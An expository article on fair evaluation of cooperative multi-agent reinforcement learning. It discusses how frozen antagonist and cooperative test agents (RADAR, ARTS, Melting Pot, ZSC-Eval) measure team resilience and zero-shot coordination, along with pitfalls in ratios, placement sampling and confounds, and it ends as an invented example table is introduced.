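# Fair tests of performance and resilience in multi-agent reinforcement learning

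## Cooperative agents, antagonists and the meaning of a fair test

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that observes part of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that rates the outcome. In cooperative MARL, all agents receive the same reward, so they succeed or fail as a team. Researchers apply these methods to traffic signals, warehouse robots and power grids, where one agent can break down, receive new software or fall under an attacker's control while the others keep working.

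A method is a learning algorithm, and each of its training runs yields one team. Anyone choosing between methods needs to know how well their teams work when nothing goes wrong and how well they cope when some members fail. *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) proposes a scheme that tests every method with the same set of test agents, along with a training method called RADAR. The paper's simulated factory is the running example here.

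### The factory

The factory is a grid of machines joined by conveyor belts. Each agent has a list of four random tasks, split into two buckets, and each task needs a particular type of machine. At every time step an agent moves north, south, west or east, joins the queue of the machine where it stands, or does nothing. Each machine processes one agent from its queue per step. If a task in that agent's current bucket matches the machine, the task comes off the list. An agent with an empty list still has to reach an exit. An episode, or one run of the factory, lasts at most 50 steps.

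The belts make this a team problem because agents travel along them in both directions but can share a position only at a hub. An agent that stands still on a belt therefore blocks any other agent that needs to pass.

The team gains 1 point for each finished task and 1 more when an agent with an empty list reaches an exit. It loses 0.01 points per step for every agent that is not yet done. Four agents can therefore collect just under 20 points. Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020) used an earlier version of the factory in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, with a penalty of 0.1 points per step. Four agents that idle for a whole episode lose 20 points in the earlier version and 2 in the later one. This difference in score for identical behaviour is one reason to be careful with raw reward as a measure.

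Training aims at the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps after time $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Both factory papers use $\gamma = 0.95$, so a point earned 14 steps later counts about half as much as a point earned now.

Each agent sees only a 5 × 5 area of the floor and does not know the other agents' tasks. Because of this partial observation, an agent often has to act on what it remembers as well as what it sees. Its policy is the rule that turns its history of observations and actions into the next action, or into probabilities over actions. The policies of all agents together form the joint policy. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the formal model, the decentralised partially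 observable Markov decision process, and notes that the effort of solving it optimally grows essentially doubly exponentially. Practical methods use approximations, and two methods can produce teams that behave quite differently.

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents, which makes it hard for a single controller to run the whole factory. With six actions per agent, four agents have 1,296 joint actions and sixteen have about 2.8 trillion. Most methods instead use centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use the full state of the factory and the actions of all agents. After training, each agent acts only on its own history, so if one fails, no central controller can detect the failure and reroute the others.

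### Protagonists and antagonists

A protagonist is an agent on the team under test that pursues the team's task. An antagonist replaces a team member and works against the task, representing a failure or an attack. In the factory papers, an antagonist's reward is the negative of the protagonists' reward. The antagonist ratio is the number of antagonists divided by the total number of agents, so one antagonist in a team of four gives a ratio of 1/4.

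One antagonist can do a great deal of harm by parking on the path behind the entry. Phan and colleagues based the best score a team could expect in the four-agent factory on this blockade. They scored teams by the protagonist completion rate, the share of protagonists that finish their task lists, so the antagonists' own tasks do not count.

A team can also fail when the agents that replace some of its members are not hostile. For example, a factory operator may update two of four agents with new software, leaving the team with two agents that pursue the same task but learned it elsewhere.

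### Why a training curve cannot measure resilience

A training curve plots a team's score against the number of training episodes. Every point comes from agents that have learned together and adapted to one another. Four factory agents might, for instance, learn to give way to whichever agent comes from the north. The opposite rule would work equally well, and an agent from another training run may follow it.

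Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, call such habits arbitrary conventions and describe the usual test for them. It compares the self-play score, the average return of agents that trained together, with the cross-play score, the average return of teams that mix agents from separate training runs. These runs commonly differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. A large gap between the scores means the agents rely on conventions from their own run.

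The gap between self-play and cross-play performance varies by task. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reports that agents may fail to cooperate even with partners trained by the same algorithm from a different seed. In simulated driving, by contrast, *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) found that cross-play performance closely matched self-play across five independently trained seeds. Training curves could not have distinguished the two cases.

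The training curve is even less informative when the replacements are hostile. In their 2020 factory experiments, Phan and colleagues trained teams for 5,000 episodes at fixed antagonist ratios and repeated each setting 50 times. In the four-agent factory, the method QMIX brought its protagonists to a completion rate close to 1 both without antagonists and with three antagonists in every team of four (a ratio of 0.75), so the two curves look much alike. Phan and colleagues then drew teams at random from the finished runs and tested them with antagonists from other runs, for 100 episodes per pairing. At test ratios of 0.75 and above, the protagonists trained without antagonists never exceeded a completion rate of one half, while those trained at 0.75 were highly resilient. The protagonists trained at 0.75 did less well with cooperatively trained agents from other runs. Phan and colleagues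 suspect that they had learned to behave conservatively, since a protagonist in this set-up cannot tell which of the other agents are antagonists.

The curves also came from different conditions. One recorded a team of four cooperative agents, and the other recorded a single protagonist among three antagonists that were still learning, so curves of the same height did not mean that the conditions were equally difficult. A flat curve is also ambiguous, because the task can be too hard for a method even without antagonists. In the eight-agent factory, when a simpler method trained each agent independently with no antagonist present, no agent finished during training.

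### The methods under comparison

Most of the methods below learn a value function, which estimates the expected return. In an actor-critic method, this estimate (the critic) guides the training of the policy (the actor). A shared reward makes the estimate harder to use because it doesn't show which agent earned the team's point. This is called the credit-assignment problem, and several methods differ mainly in how they handle it.

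| Method | How it trains | Antagonists in training |
|---|---|---|
| Independent actor-critic (IAC) | Each agent learns its own actor and critic from its own history | None |
| COMA | A central critic compares each agent's action with that agent's alternatives | None |
| VDN | The team's value is the sum of one value per agent | None |
| QMIX | A network combines the agents' values so that raising one never lowers the team's value | None |
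| MADDPG | Each agent has a critic with access to global information during training | None |
| MAPPO | A central critic supports PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update moves a policy | None |
| HAPPO | A relative of MAPPO that updates separate agents' policies one after another | None |
| Minimax-Q | An agent learns the best response to the worst an opponent can do | One opponent |
| M3DDPG | A variant of MADDPG in which each agent treats all others as adversaries | All other agents, within the critic |
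| ARTS | Protagonists and antagonists learn at the same time | A fixed ratio |
| RADAR | Protagonists and antagonists learn in turns, each side with its own VDN | A ratio drawn at random for each phase |

ARTS is the training scheme from the 2020 factory paper, and RADAR is its successor. The seven methods without antagonists are designed to maximise the return of a team whose members all cooperate, so a low resilience score for one of them does not mean that it does this badly.

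### Robustness, resilience and recovery

Researchers in this field use "robustness" and "resilience" in conflicting ways. Phan and colleagues borrow "resilience" from the study of distributed systems and use it to mean that when some agents behave erroneously, the rest should degrade gracefully and not fail entirely. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, would call that robustness. They define robustness as the ability to withstand a disturbance while it lasts, and resilience as the ability to recover from it. For example, a power grid is robust if it keeps much of its supply during an earthquake, and resilient if it resumes operation after a blackout. They criticise earlier MARL papers for using the words interchangeably, and their case studies show that a team can have one ability without the other.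 Some teams recovered from a wide range of disturbed starting positions yet failed under persistent noise, and others did the reverse.

*Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL* (Shraga, Azran and colleagues, 2025) adds a definition of resilience in which the environment changes but no agent fails. A group is resilient if it keeps at least a fixed fraction of its original performance when the environment changes by a bounded amount, as when cave-ins block the tunnels of a simulated mine. The paper acknowledges that agents that do nothing can look highly resilient under this definition. For example, an idle factory team completes no tasks before or during a disturbance, so its performance doesn't drop.

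Here, resilience means how well the remaining protagonists do while other agents have failed or turned antagonist. Recovery means how well a team does after the disturbance ends. If an antagonist blocks a belt for twenty steps and then becomes an ordinary worker again, performance while the belt is blocked measures resilience, and performance afterwards measures recovery. The term "robustness" appears only for measurements published under that name, mostly of performance under noise in observations or actions, or in a changed environment.

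A robustness or resilience score should be reported with the disturbance used in the test. In more than 82,000 experiments with MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, Li and colleagues found that robustness did not carry over from one kind of disturbance to another. A team that copes with noise in the actions of all agents may still fail when a single agent's observations are noisy.

### What makes a comparison fair

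"Fair" has a second meaning in MARL, which plays no part here. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for episodes in which a trained team distributes reward unevenly among its members. They measure evenness with Jain's fairness index,

$$\text{JFI} = \frac{\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i\right)^2}{N \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i^2}$$

where $x_i$ is the total reward of agent $i$ in a team of $N$. The index is 1 when all agents receive the same and $1/N$ when one agent receives everything. In a cooperative team with a single shared reward all the $x_i$ are equal by construction, so (unless they are all zero) the index is always 1, however good or bad the team.

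Here, a comparison is fair if the choice of test favors no method. Phan and colleagues claim theirs is fair because all methods face the same test agents. That removes one source of bias, but a comparison can still go wrong in two other ways.

The most obvious fault is testing different methods against different antagonists. Earlier studies often trained a new antagonist against each finished team. Such an antagonist can find weaknesses that a general-purpose one misses, but the result then depends on how well its training went. The 2020 factory experiments give an idea of the size of the effect. Averaged over the same teams, with three of every four agents being antagonists, the strongest antagonists kept protagonists from finishing 67% of the time, while those trained with QMIX did so no more than 60% of the time. A method tested against the weaker antagonists would have looked more resilient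 only because of its opponents.

It is harder to spot the problem when a single number mixes performance with resilience. Suppose 90% of agents complete their tasks under one method without failures and 30% with them, while another method achieves 60% in both cases. Their averages are equal, but an operator who expects failures would want the second. Raw return makes the comparison even less clear, because a team of four working agents can earn about twice as much as two working agents alongside two antagonists that finish nothing, even if every protagonist completes its tasks. Performance under ideal conditions is not a substitute for measuring resilience either. Li and colleagues found that better cooperation was associated with better robustness under mild disturbances, but that the link weakened as the disturbances grew.

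Even with identical antagonists and separate scores, the test may match the scenario in which one method trained. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) examined this problem with cooperative partners from four training procedures. Agents trained with ordinary MARL partners averaged 242.7 points with partners from that procedure, nearly all of them unseen, and 222.7 with partners from the other three. The uncertainty interval for this drop includes zero, so the drop alone is weak evidence, but the scores of agents from two other procedures also depended on the source of their partners. To compare agents, the paper used only partners from procedures that neither group had trained with. In that test, agents trained with deliberately slow and inconsistent partners scored 27.5 points more than the MARL-trained agents, with an interval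 from 8.7 to 52.7.

The RADAR experiments have no such restriction. Phan and colleagues used fixed-ratio versions of RADAR to produce all their test agents, both cooperative and hostile. Every method therefore faced the same agents, but those agents came from close variants of one of the methods being compared.

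## A shared set of test agents for every method

In the RADAR test scheme, Phan and colleagues train the test agents before training any of the compared methods. No team can adapt to these agents in advance.

### The test scheme step by step

Suppose a tester wants to know how a team of four factory agents copes with one antagonist. The tester first trains protagonists and antagonists against each other in a separate process. This produces four antagonists, one for each position in the team, because every agent has its own neural network. The tester keeps these antagonists and freezes them, so that their networks no longer change. If they kept learning during the tests, the last team tested would face stronger opponents than the first.

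At the start of each test episode, the tester randomly picks which team members to replace. If the tester picks the third agent, the third antagonist takes its place and the other three agents stay. The mixed team runs the episode without learning, and the tester records the protagonist completion rate. Phan and colleagues run 50 episodes for each test and average the results.

The frozen agents and the ratio together make up a test case:

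$$c = (f', R')$$

Here $f'$ is the set of test agents and $R'$ is the share of the team that they replace. A test suite is a collection of such cases. The RADAR suite contains the following sets:

| Test set | Replacements | Ratio | Team of four under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | None | 0 | All four agents trained together |
| Cooperation | Cooperative agents from other training runs | 1/2 | Two remain |
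| Failure | Antagonists from other training runs | 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 | Three, two or one remain |

Phan and colleagues call $R'$ the antagonist ratio in every set, although the replacements in the cooperation set pursue the team's task. The score counts only the remaining members of the team under test, so a skilled replacement cannot raise it by finishing its own task list.

Most papers on cooperative MARL report only the ideal case. The RADAR paper concentrates on two other measures. Cooperation performance is the average score over the cooperation set, and worst-case performance is the lowest score across the cooperation and failure cases. A team's worst case can therefore come from unfamiliar agents that are trying to cooperate. For example, a team might get around a hostile blockade but get stuck when two cooperative newcomers follow different traffic rules.

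### ARTS as a test procedure

The idea of inserting trained agents into someone else's team comes from ARTS, an algorithm that Phan and colleagues published in 2020. In each round, ARTS draws the positions of the antagonists, assembles the mixed team, runs one episode and updates a statistic such as the completion rate. Both sides then learn from the episode, unless learning is switched off. Without learning, the same algorithm serves as a test procedure in which the antagonist ratio sets the difficulty.

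This is a black-box test, so the tester must be able to run the team's agents but doesn't need to know how they learned or what their networks contain. The motive comes from software engineering, where testing typically accounts for half of development costs and a general test suite can recheck a system after each update. In *Emergence and Resilience in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Phan (2023) states the aim more broadly, saying that dedicated sets of cooperative and adversarial agents should make it possible to evaluate the resilience of any multi-agent system.

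Phan and colleagues also note in the 2020 paper that ARTS cannot verify a system, since a team can pass a test and still have flaws that the test didn't trigger. They therefore call a system that passes a variety of test suites resilient rather than correct. The findings of Li and colleagues on different disturbances support requiring varied suites, since passing a single suite is weak evidence about failures that the suite leaves out.

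ARTS and the RADAR scheme choose test opponents differently, which affects fairness. Phan and colleagues drew the ARTS antagonists at random for each team, so two methods faced the same kind of opponent but not necessarily the same individuals. The RADAR suite uses the same individuals for every method.

### The RADAR experiment

Phan and colleagues compared five methods: RADAR, IAC, COMA, M3DDPG and a version of QMIX that serves as the critic in an actor-critic method. They used the factory with 4 and with 16 agents, and a predator-prey game with either 4 predators and 2 prey on a 7 × 7 grid or 8 predators and 4 prey on a 10 × 10 grid.

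The predators are the learning agents, and the prey move at random. A predator captures a prey by moving onto its position while another predator is within sight, which earns the whole team 1 point. The prey then reappears elsewhere. The score is the number of captures per protagonist, counting only those in which a protagonist moved onto the prey's position. The second predator may be any agent, so a lone protagonist among three antagonists can still capture prey if one of them comes into view. Antagonists can harm the team in this game by keeping their distance, whereas in the factory they have to get in the way.

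Before comparing the methods, Phan and colleagues trained 10 test cases for each set with fixed-ratio versions of RADAR. They then did 20 training runs of each method, each lasting 40,000 episodes, or 2 million time steps. After every 10 episodes, they tested the team on the whole suite.

The paper gives the results as curves, which support the following order of the methods:

| Environment | Cooperation performance | Worst-case performance |
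|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey, 4 agents | COMA, QMIX and IAC lead, RADAR slightly behind, M3DDPG last | COMA, QMIX and IAC compete with RADAR, M3DDPG last |
| Predator-prey, 8 agents | COMA, QMIX and IAC lead, RADAR slightly behind, M3DDPG last | RADAR clearly first, M3DDPG last |
| Factory, 4 agents | COMA, QMIX and IAC lead, RADAR slightly behind, M3DDPG last | RADAR clearly first, M3DDPG last |
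| Factory, 16 agents | RADAR first, M3DDPG last | RADAR clearly first, M3DDPG last |

Training with antagonists thus seems to weaken cooperation a little but add a good deal of protection. Phan and colleagues suspect that the randomly inserted antagonists create some overhead in training. In the factory, COMA, QMIX and IAC had especially poor worst-case performance with 16 agents, although the researchers had expected larger teams to be more resilient because more agents can compensate for a failure.

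M3DDPG's last place is hard to attribute to a lack of resilience, because its teams also came last with cooperative partners. Phan and colleagues suggest that the method received too little training signal to learn the task. The results for the 16-agent factory are similarly unclear, because the paper plots ideal performance for RADAR and its variants but not for COMA, QMIX or IAC. A poor cooperation score for one of those three methods may only mean that the team never learned the task. To rule this out, a comparison needs to report every method's ideal score next to its cooperation score.

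### Advantages of a shared suite

Any weakness in a shared suite of test agents affects the tests of all methods. It can still matter more for some methods than for others, because the same ten antagonists may all miss a flaw in one team and all find a flaw in another.

Sharing test agents considerably reduces the training needed. Five methods with 20 runs each produce 100 trained teams per environment. Training new antagonists against each team at three ratios would take 300 additional runs, while the shared suite takes 30, or 40 with the cooperative test agents. The same suite can also test later methods without training any new test agents.

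The suite has four sets of 10 cases, one for cooperation and three for failures. Each of the 40 cases runs for 50 episodes, which makes 2,000 test episodes after every 10 episodes of training. A test episode takes less computation than a training episode because it involves no learning, but at a ratio of 200 to 1, most of the simulated factory time goes into testing. A tester with less computing power could run the same suite less often.

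Testing throughout training shows how resilience develops, which a single test at the end would miss. For example, one RADAR variant that trained with a single protagonist improved fastest at the beginning and then declined. Such frequent testing is only practical with existing antagonists, since a tester could hardly train a new set against the team after every 10 episodes.

### Partners who cooperate but follow other habits

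The cooperation set covers clashes between conventions, as when two agents meet head-on on a belt and each waits for the other until the episode ends. Phan and colleagues had already seen signs of such clashes in 2020, when they tested teams in equal mixtures with cooperative agents from other runs. In the four-agent factory, QMIX teams coped well with these partners, while teams from the simpler, independent method did relatively poorly. In the 2020 training curves, the simpler method also learned much more slowly, so part of its low score is probably due to weak agents rather than clashing conventions.

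Research on zero-shot coordination, which means cooperation with new partners without further training, studies this problem on its own. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* describes inter-algorithm cross-play, a variant of the cross-play test in which the partners were trained with a different algorithm.

The RADAR cooperation set mixes this variant with ordinary cross-play. All its test agents come from RADAR without antagonists, which amounts to VDN in an actor-critic method. A COMA or QMIX team is therefore paired with agents trained by a different algorithm. RADAR is paired with agents trained by a similar one, and its variant without antagonists is paired with agents that differ from its own only by training run. COMA, QMIX and IAC still had the best cooperation scores in three of the four environments, so this similarity cannot have been decisive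 there. It may partly explain why RADAR came first in the fourth, the 16-agent factory. Testing with cooperative agents from several algorithms would show whether it does.

#### Melting Pot

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), published in the same year as RADAR, introduced a larger suite on the same principle, with more than 80 test scenarios built from 21 games. Each scenario combines a game with a background population, a group of agents trained only for testing. The agents under test, called the focal population, may practise the game for any length of time but never with the background agents, much as an image classifier never trains on its test images.

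Only the focal agents count towards the main score, as in RADAR. Leibo and colleagues distinguish scenarios by which side is in the majority. In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the strangers and have to sustain their own cooperation. In visitor mode, the strangers outnumber the focal agents, which often have to recognise and follow the habits of the majority. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) still emphasises unfamiliar individuals, typically mixed with familiar ones. The RADAR cooperation set, with its single ratio of 1/2, covers neither mode. A factory that updates one agent out of four, or all but one, would need further test cases.

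Melting Pot's background agents are made more deliberately than those in the RADAR suite. A designer decides how an agent should behave and writes a reward that produces this behaviour. If one reward is not enough, the designer trains several simple behaviours and chains them with a few lines of code. In a game about keeping a river clean, for instance, one background agent cleans only while others are cleaning. The designer then watches each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and rejects those that do not behave as intended, whereas the RADAR paper describes no such check.

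Leibo and colleagues tested three learning methods and prosocial variants of them, in which all players share the reward during training. Several teams scored well in training and poorly in the test scenarios. In two of the games, the prosocial variants of two methods matched the ordinary versions in training but scored closer to random play in the tests. The prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, and background agents that refused to cooperate exploited them. Because those background agents pursued their own interests, this is only weak evidence about how the teams would perform with unfamiliar agents that mean well.

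A chemistry game is closer to the factory's problem. One method did well in the game during training and in the other scenarios, but poorly when copies of a single agent had to fill all the positions. Some of its agents had specialised and relied on others to do the rest. Melting Pot penalises such fixed roles because it draws the focal agents independently. The RADAR scheme penalises them less because each test agent takes over the position it trained for.

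In the cooking games, none of the tested agents scored above random play even in training, so nothing can be learned about cooperation by testing them with strangers. Leibo and colleagues compare such results with the scores of two reference agents, one that acts at random and one that trains directly on the test scenario. These scores roughly indicate the lowest and highest to expect. The RADAR paper gives a comparable upper reference only for the four-agent factory.

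#### ZSC-Eval

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *ZSC-Eval* that the common approach of letting the compared methods supply one another's cooperative test partners favours methods that trained with similar partners. Removing those partners does not solve the problem, because different methods would then face different tests. Random agents are unfamiliar to every method but cooperate badly, and programs that imitate recorded human play do not fully behave like people.

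ZSC-Eval instead generates its own partners. One agent receives the normal reward of the game plus bonuses or penalties for certain events. In the factory, these events could include waiting at a hub or joining a particular queue. The other agents receive only the normal reward and learn to respond to the first agent's preferences. The normal reward gives the first agent a reason not to sabotage the task. Each run produces a partner with a recognisable style and an approximate best response, which is an agent that has learned to work with that partner as well as possible.

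Many of these partners call for the same response. Two factory agents may take different routes, but if both always give way, the right answer to both is to drive on. Wang and colleagues therefore select partners by the diversity of the best responses. They count how often each event occurs when a best response plays with its partner, collect the counts in a vector $\theta_i$ and calculate

$$\text{BR-Div} = \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j$$

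for a group of partners. The determinant is zero if two best responses have identical counts, so a group with duplicates scores nothing. The procedure samples many groups and keeps the one with the highest value. It then adds earlier versions of the selected partners, from a point in training at which they achieved about half the final score, so that the suite also contains less skilled partners.

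The resulting score compares the agent under test with the best response to the same partner. If $J(\pi, p)$ is the expected return of agent $\pi$ with partner $p$, the score for a single partner is

$$\frac{J(\pi, p)}{J(\widehat{BR}(p), p)}$$

where $\widehat{BR}(p)$ is the approximate best response. An agent that earns 16 points with a weak partner, when 20 were possible, gets 0.8. An agent that earns 80 out of 100 with a strong partner gets 0.8 as well. The average return would give the strong partner five times as much weight. Wang and colleagues average the middle half of these values over all partners.

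They checked the suite against people in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Five methods played with human partners in two kitchen layouts, and Wang and colleagues ranked the methods by the results. They then ranked them again with three kinds of artificial partners. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order as with people:

| Artificial partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
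|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Imitations of human players | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Agents trained in self-play | 0.70 | 0.10 |

In Counter Circuit, the method COLE fell from first with self-play partners to fourth with people, while HSP rose from fourth to first. Neither method changed between the tests, so the choice of partners alone reversed their order. With only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, but the drop to 0.10 is much larger.

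ZSC-Eval is not entirely neutral either. HSP trains with partners that follow hidden reward functions, and ZSC-Eval builds its partners from added rewards, so the suite may favor HSP. The human results in Counter Circuit support HSP's high rank there, but its rank on other tasks would need separate checks. The designer must also choose the events by hand, and Wang and colleagues concede that no list of events will cover every partner an agent could meet.

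Even so, the suite shows how much performance can drop when agents play with unfamiliar partners, even cooperative ones. In a small football scenario, agents trained only in self-play reached 0.20 of the best-response score, while six methods designed for unfamiliar partners reached between 0.66 and 0.81. The test partners had all kept the normal reward for playing well, so sabotage is unlikely to explain the low score.

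The size of the gap depends on the task. In two of the older Overcooked kitchens, self-play agents did well and the methods scored nearly the same. The differences grew when Wang and colleagues used layouts that forced the cooks to interact more often, or added more recipes. In a factory test, the belts must therefore be narrow or crowded enough for the agents to meet, because incompatible habits won't affect the score if each agent can finish its tasks without encountering another.

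Results also depend on the partners' skill. All the tested methods came closer to the best response with moderately skilled partners than with experts, and training with a larger population of partners helped less when the test partners were experts. A cooperation set with only one skill level can therefore misrepresent how a team will work with others.

Agents are usually prepared for unfamiliar partners by training with more diverse ones, but Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, report that this often fails to produce reliable cooperation. Their method blocks some environment states during training, which creates many virtual variants of the task and exposes agents to a wide range of imperfect partner behaviour. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, keep a single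 training partner and vary the task itself, using generators that can create billions of solvable coordination problems. Their agents outperformed competing methods when working with real people. A suite of frozen test agents can evaluate such methods without special rules because it requires only finished agents, not a population of training partners.

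## How many agents are replaced, and which

Once the test agents are frozen, the tester has to decide how many of them join the team and which teammates they replace. Either decision can change a method's score.

### From a ratio to whole agents

Phan and colleagues set the number through the antagonist ratio $R$, the share of antagonists in the team. The ratio has to yield a whole number of agents, but a quarter of a ten-agent team is two and a half. The RADAR paper rounds the antagonists up and the protagonists down:

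$$|D_{\text{ant}}| = \lceil R N \rceil, \qquad |D_{\text{pro}}| = \lfloor (1-R) N \rfloor$$

Here $N$ is the size of the team, and $|D_{\text{ant}}|$ and $|D_{\text{pro}}|$ are the numbers of antagonists and protagonists. Rounding makes no difference in the RADAR tests, because a quarter, a half and three quarters of 4, 8 or 16 agents are whole numbers. It does affect RADAR's training, which draws a new ratio for each phase of ten episodes. All values from 0 up to, but not including, 1 are equally likely. For a team of four, this gives:

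| Ratio drawn | Antagonists, rounded up as printed | Antagonists, if rounded down |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Between 1/4 and 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Between 1/2 and 3/4 | 3 | 2 |
| Between 3/4 and 1 | 4 | 3 |

Under the printed formula, RADAR would train with one, two, three or four antagonists equally often, and almost never with none, because that requires a draw of exactly 0. The protagonists would therefore hardly ever practise as a full team. A quarter of the phases would contain no protagonists, so about 500 of the 2,000 phases reserved for training protagonists would not train any. In antagonist phases without protagonists, the learning target would be zero whatever the antagonists did, because RADAR multiplies the return by the share of protagonists in the team.

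This could explain part of RADAR's small deficit with cooperative partners, but two details in the paper cast doubt on whether the experiments rounded up. Excluding the value 1 makes sense as a way to keep at least one protagonist, which works only if the number of antagonists is rounded down. Phan and colleagues also discuss the computation needed for protagonist phases without antagonists, which the printed formula practically rules out. Their released code would need to be checked before attributing the results to rounding. The effect would be smaller in larger teams, since with 16 agents only one phase in 16 would lack protagonists.

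At a fixed ratio, more agents also fail at once in a larger team. A ratio of 1/4 means one failed agent in a team of four and four in a team of 16. This makes the poor worst-case results of COMA, QMIX and IAC with 16 agents hard to interpret. Even the mildest failure set replaced four of the 16 agents, so the experiment cannot show whether a larger team copes better when one agent fails.

Whether to keep the ratio or the number of replaced agents constant depends on the cause of the failures. If each agent in a team of 16 independently has a 1% chance of breaking down, exactly one fails about 14% of the time, while four or more fail about once in 60,000 times. A comparison meant for such breakdowns should include one antagonist at every team size. A fixed ratio better represents a faulty software update that reaches a quarter of all agents.

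### Which agents to replace

The number of ways to place $k$ antagonists in a team of $N$ is

$$\binom{N}{k} = \frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}$$

For the team sizes and ratios in the RADAR experiments, this gives:

| Team size | Ratio 1/4 | Ratio 1/2 | Ratio 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 70 | 28 |
| 16 | 1,820 | 12,870 | 1,820 |

With four agents, the 50 episodes of a test case cover each placement several times. With four antagonists among 16 agents, 50 episodes cover at most 50 of the 1,820 possible placements, or less than 3%.

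A small sample can still give a good average if the placements are about equally harmful. In the factory, all agents have the same abilities and random tasks, so positions differ only in what each agent's network has learned. Positions differ much more in teams with fixed roles. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a scenario from the strategy game StarCraft II in which a team consists of one Medivac, two Marauders and seven Marines. Only the Medivac can heal the others. If a tester replaces one random agent in each of 50 episodes, they will replace the Medivac five times on average. But they could easily replace it twice when testing one method and seven times when testing another, which would make the second method look less resilient by chance.

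This luck mostly evens out over a large experiment. Each point on a RADAR curve for a failure set is based on 20 training runs, ten test cases and 50 episodes per case, or 10,000 episodes in all. Luck is a more serious problem for a tester who compares only a few finished teams.

Averaging can also hide a weakness that depends on particular agents. Suppose the protagonists in a team of 16 complete their tasks 90% of the time, except when two particular agents are both antagonists, in which case they always fail. With four antagonists, 91 of the 1,820 possible placements (5%) include that pair, so the average completion rate falls only from 90% to 85.5%. Worst-case performance doesn't reveal the problem either, because the scheme averages over placements before taking the lowest score.

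Using the same random placements for every method removes differences in luck between them. The tester lists which agents are replaced in each episode, along with the episode's starting conditions, and uses that list for every method. If episode 17 replaces agents 2, 5, 9 and 14 in one team, it replaces the same agents in every other team. The tester can then compare the methods episode by episode. The RADAR paper describes random placements but doesn't mention reusing them across methods.

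Shared draws help less in teams without fixed roles. Agent 5 may always drive ahead in one team and always give way in another, so replacing it does different damage. It therefore helps to replace every agent equally often. For four antagonists among 16 agents, the tester can shuffle the agents, split them into four groups of four, and replace one group per episode. After 12 shuffles, or 48 episodes, every agent has been an antagonist exactly 12 times. With 50 independent draws, each agent would typically be an antagonist between about 9 and 16 times.

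If roles are known in advance, the tester can stratify the placements by running a set number of episodes for each role. In the StarCraft team, the tester could run 50 episodes with the Medivac replaced, 50 with a Marauder replaced and 50 with a Marine replaced. The three scores show which role's replacement harms the team most. To estimate the effect of a random failure, the tester weights the scores by 1/10, 2/10 and 7/10, since an unweighted average would give the single Medivac as much weight as all seven Marines together.

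### The ratio grid in ARTS

In the 2020 ARTS experiments, Phan and colleagues tested how the ratio used in training affects resilience at other ratios. They trained protagonists at ratios of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, in factories with four and eight agents, with QMIX and with DQN, in which each agent learns independently. For every combination of training and test ratio, they drew 50 pairs of protagonist and antagonist teams and ran each pair for 100 episodes, so each average covers 5,000 episodes.

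In both factories, QMIX protagonists completed their tasks more than half the time at every test ratio of 0.5 or below, regardless of their training ratio. At test ratios above 0.5, those trained at 0.5 and 0.75 were still relatively resilient. In the four-agent factory, DQN protagonists trained at higher ratios were more resilient to antagonists. In the eight-agent factory, the DQN protagonists trained at 0.75 were the most resilient at test ratios of 0.5 and above, with completion rates over 0.6, but all DQN protagonists did rather poorly at test ratios below 0.5.

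The grid is less informative about the effect of the test ratio, because the tests labelled 0 used the equal mixtures with cooperative agents from other runs, not an undisturbed team. In the four-agent factory, the tests labelled 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 therefore contained two, one, two and three unfamiliar agents, respectively.

The other three test ratios have a more serious problem, because Phan and colleagues always tested antagonists at the ratio used in their training. The test with one antagonist used an agent that had learned to work alone against three protagonists, while the test with three used agents that had learned as a group against one. Such a group might divide the work, with one member blocking the entry while the others chase the protagonist. If a team does worse in the test with three antagonists, the cause could be their larger number, their different behaviour or both.

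The RADAR failure sets have the same confound. Phan and colleagues produced the antagonists for ratios of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 with three versions of RADAR, each trained at the ratio used in its test. The comparison between methods is still valid for these tests, but the results can't show how resilience depends on the number of antagonists, because the version of RADAR changes with the number.

The confound also affects the claim that trained antagonists find flaws more reliably than agents that act at random. In the four-agent factory, the ARTS experiments tested teams with either two random agents or three trained antagonists. In the eight-agent factory, they used four random agents, compared with six or seven trained antagonists. Training probably made the antagonists more dangerous, but part of the difference may come from their greater number.

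### Separating number from behaviour

A crossed design tests every set of antagonists at every ratio. The following completion rates for a team of four are invented to show how it works:

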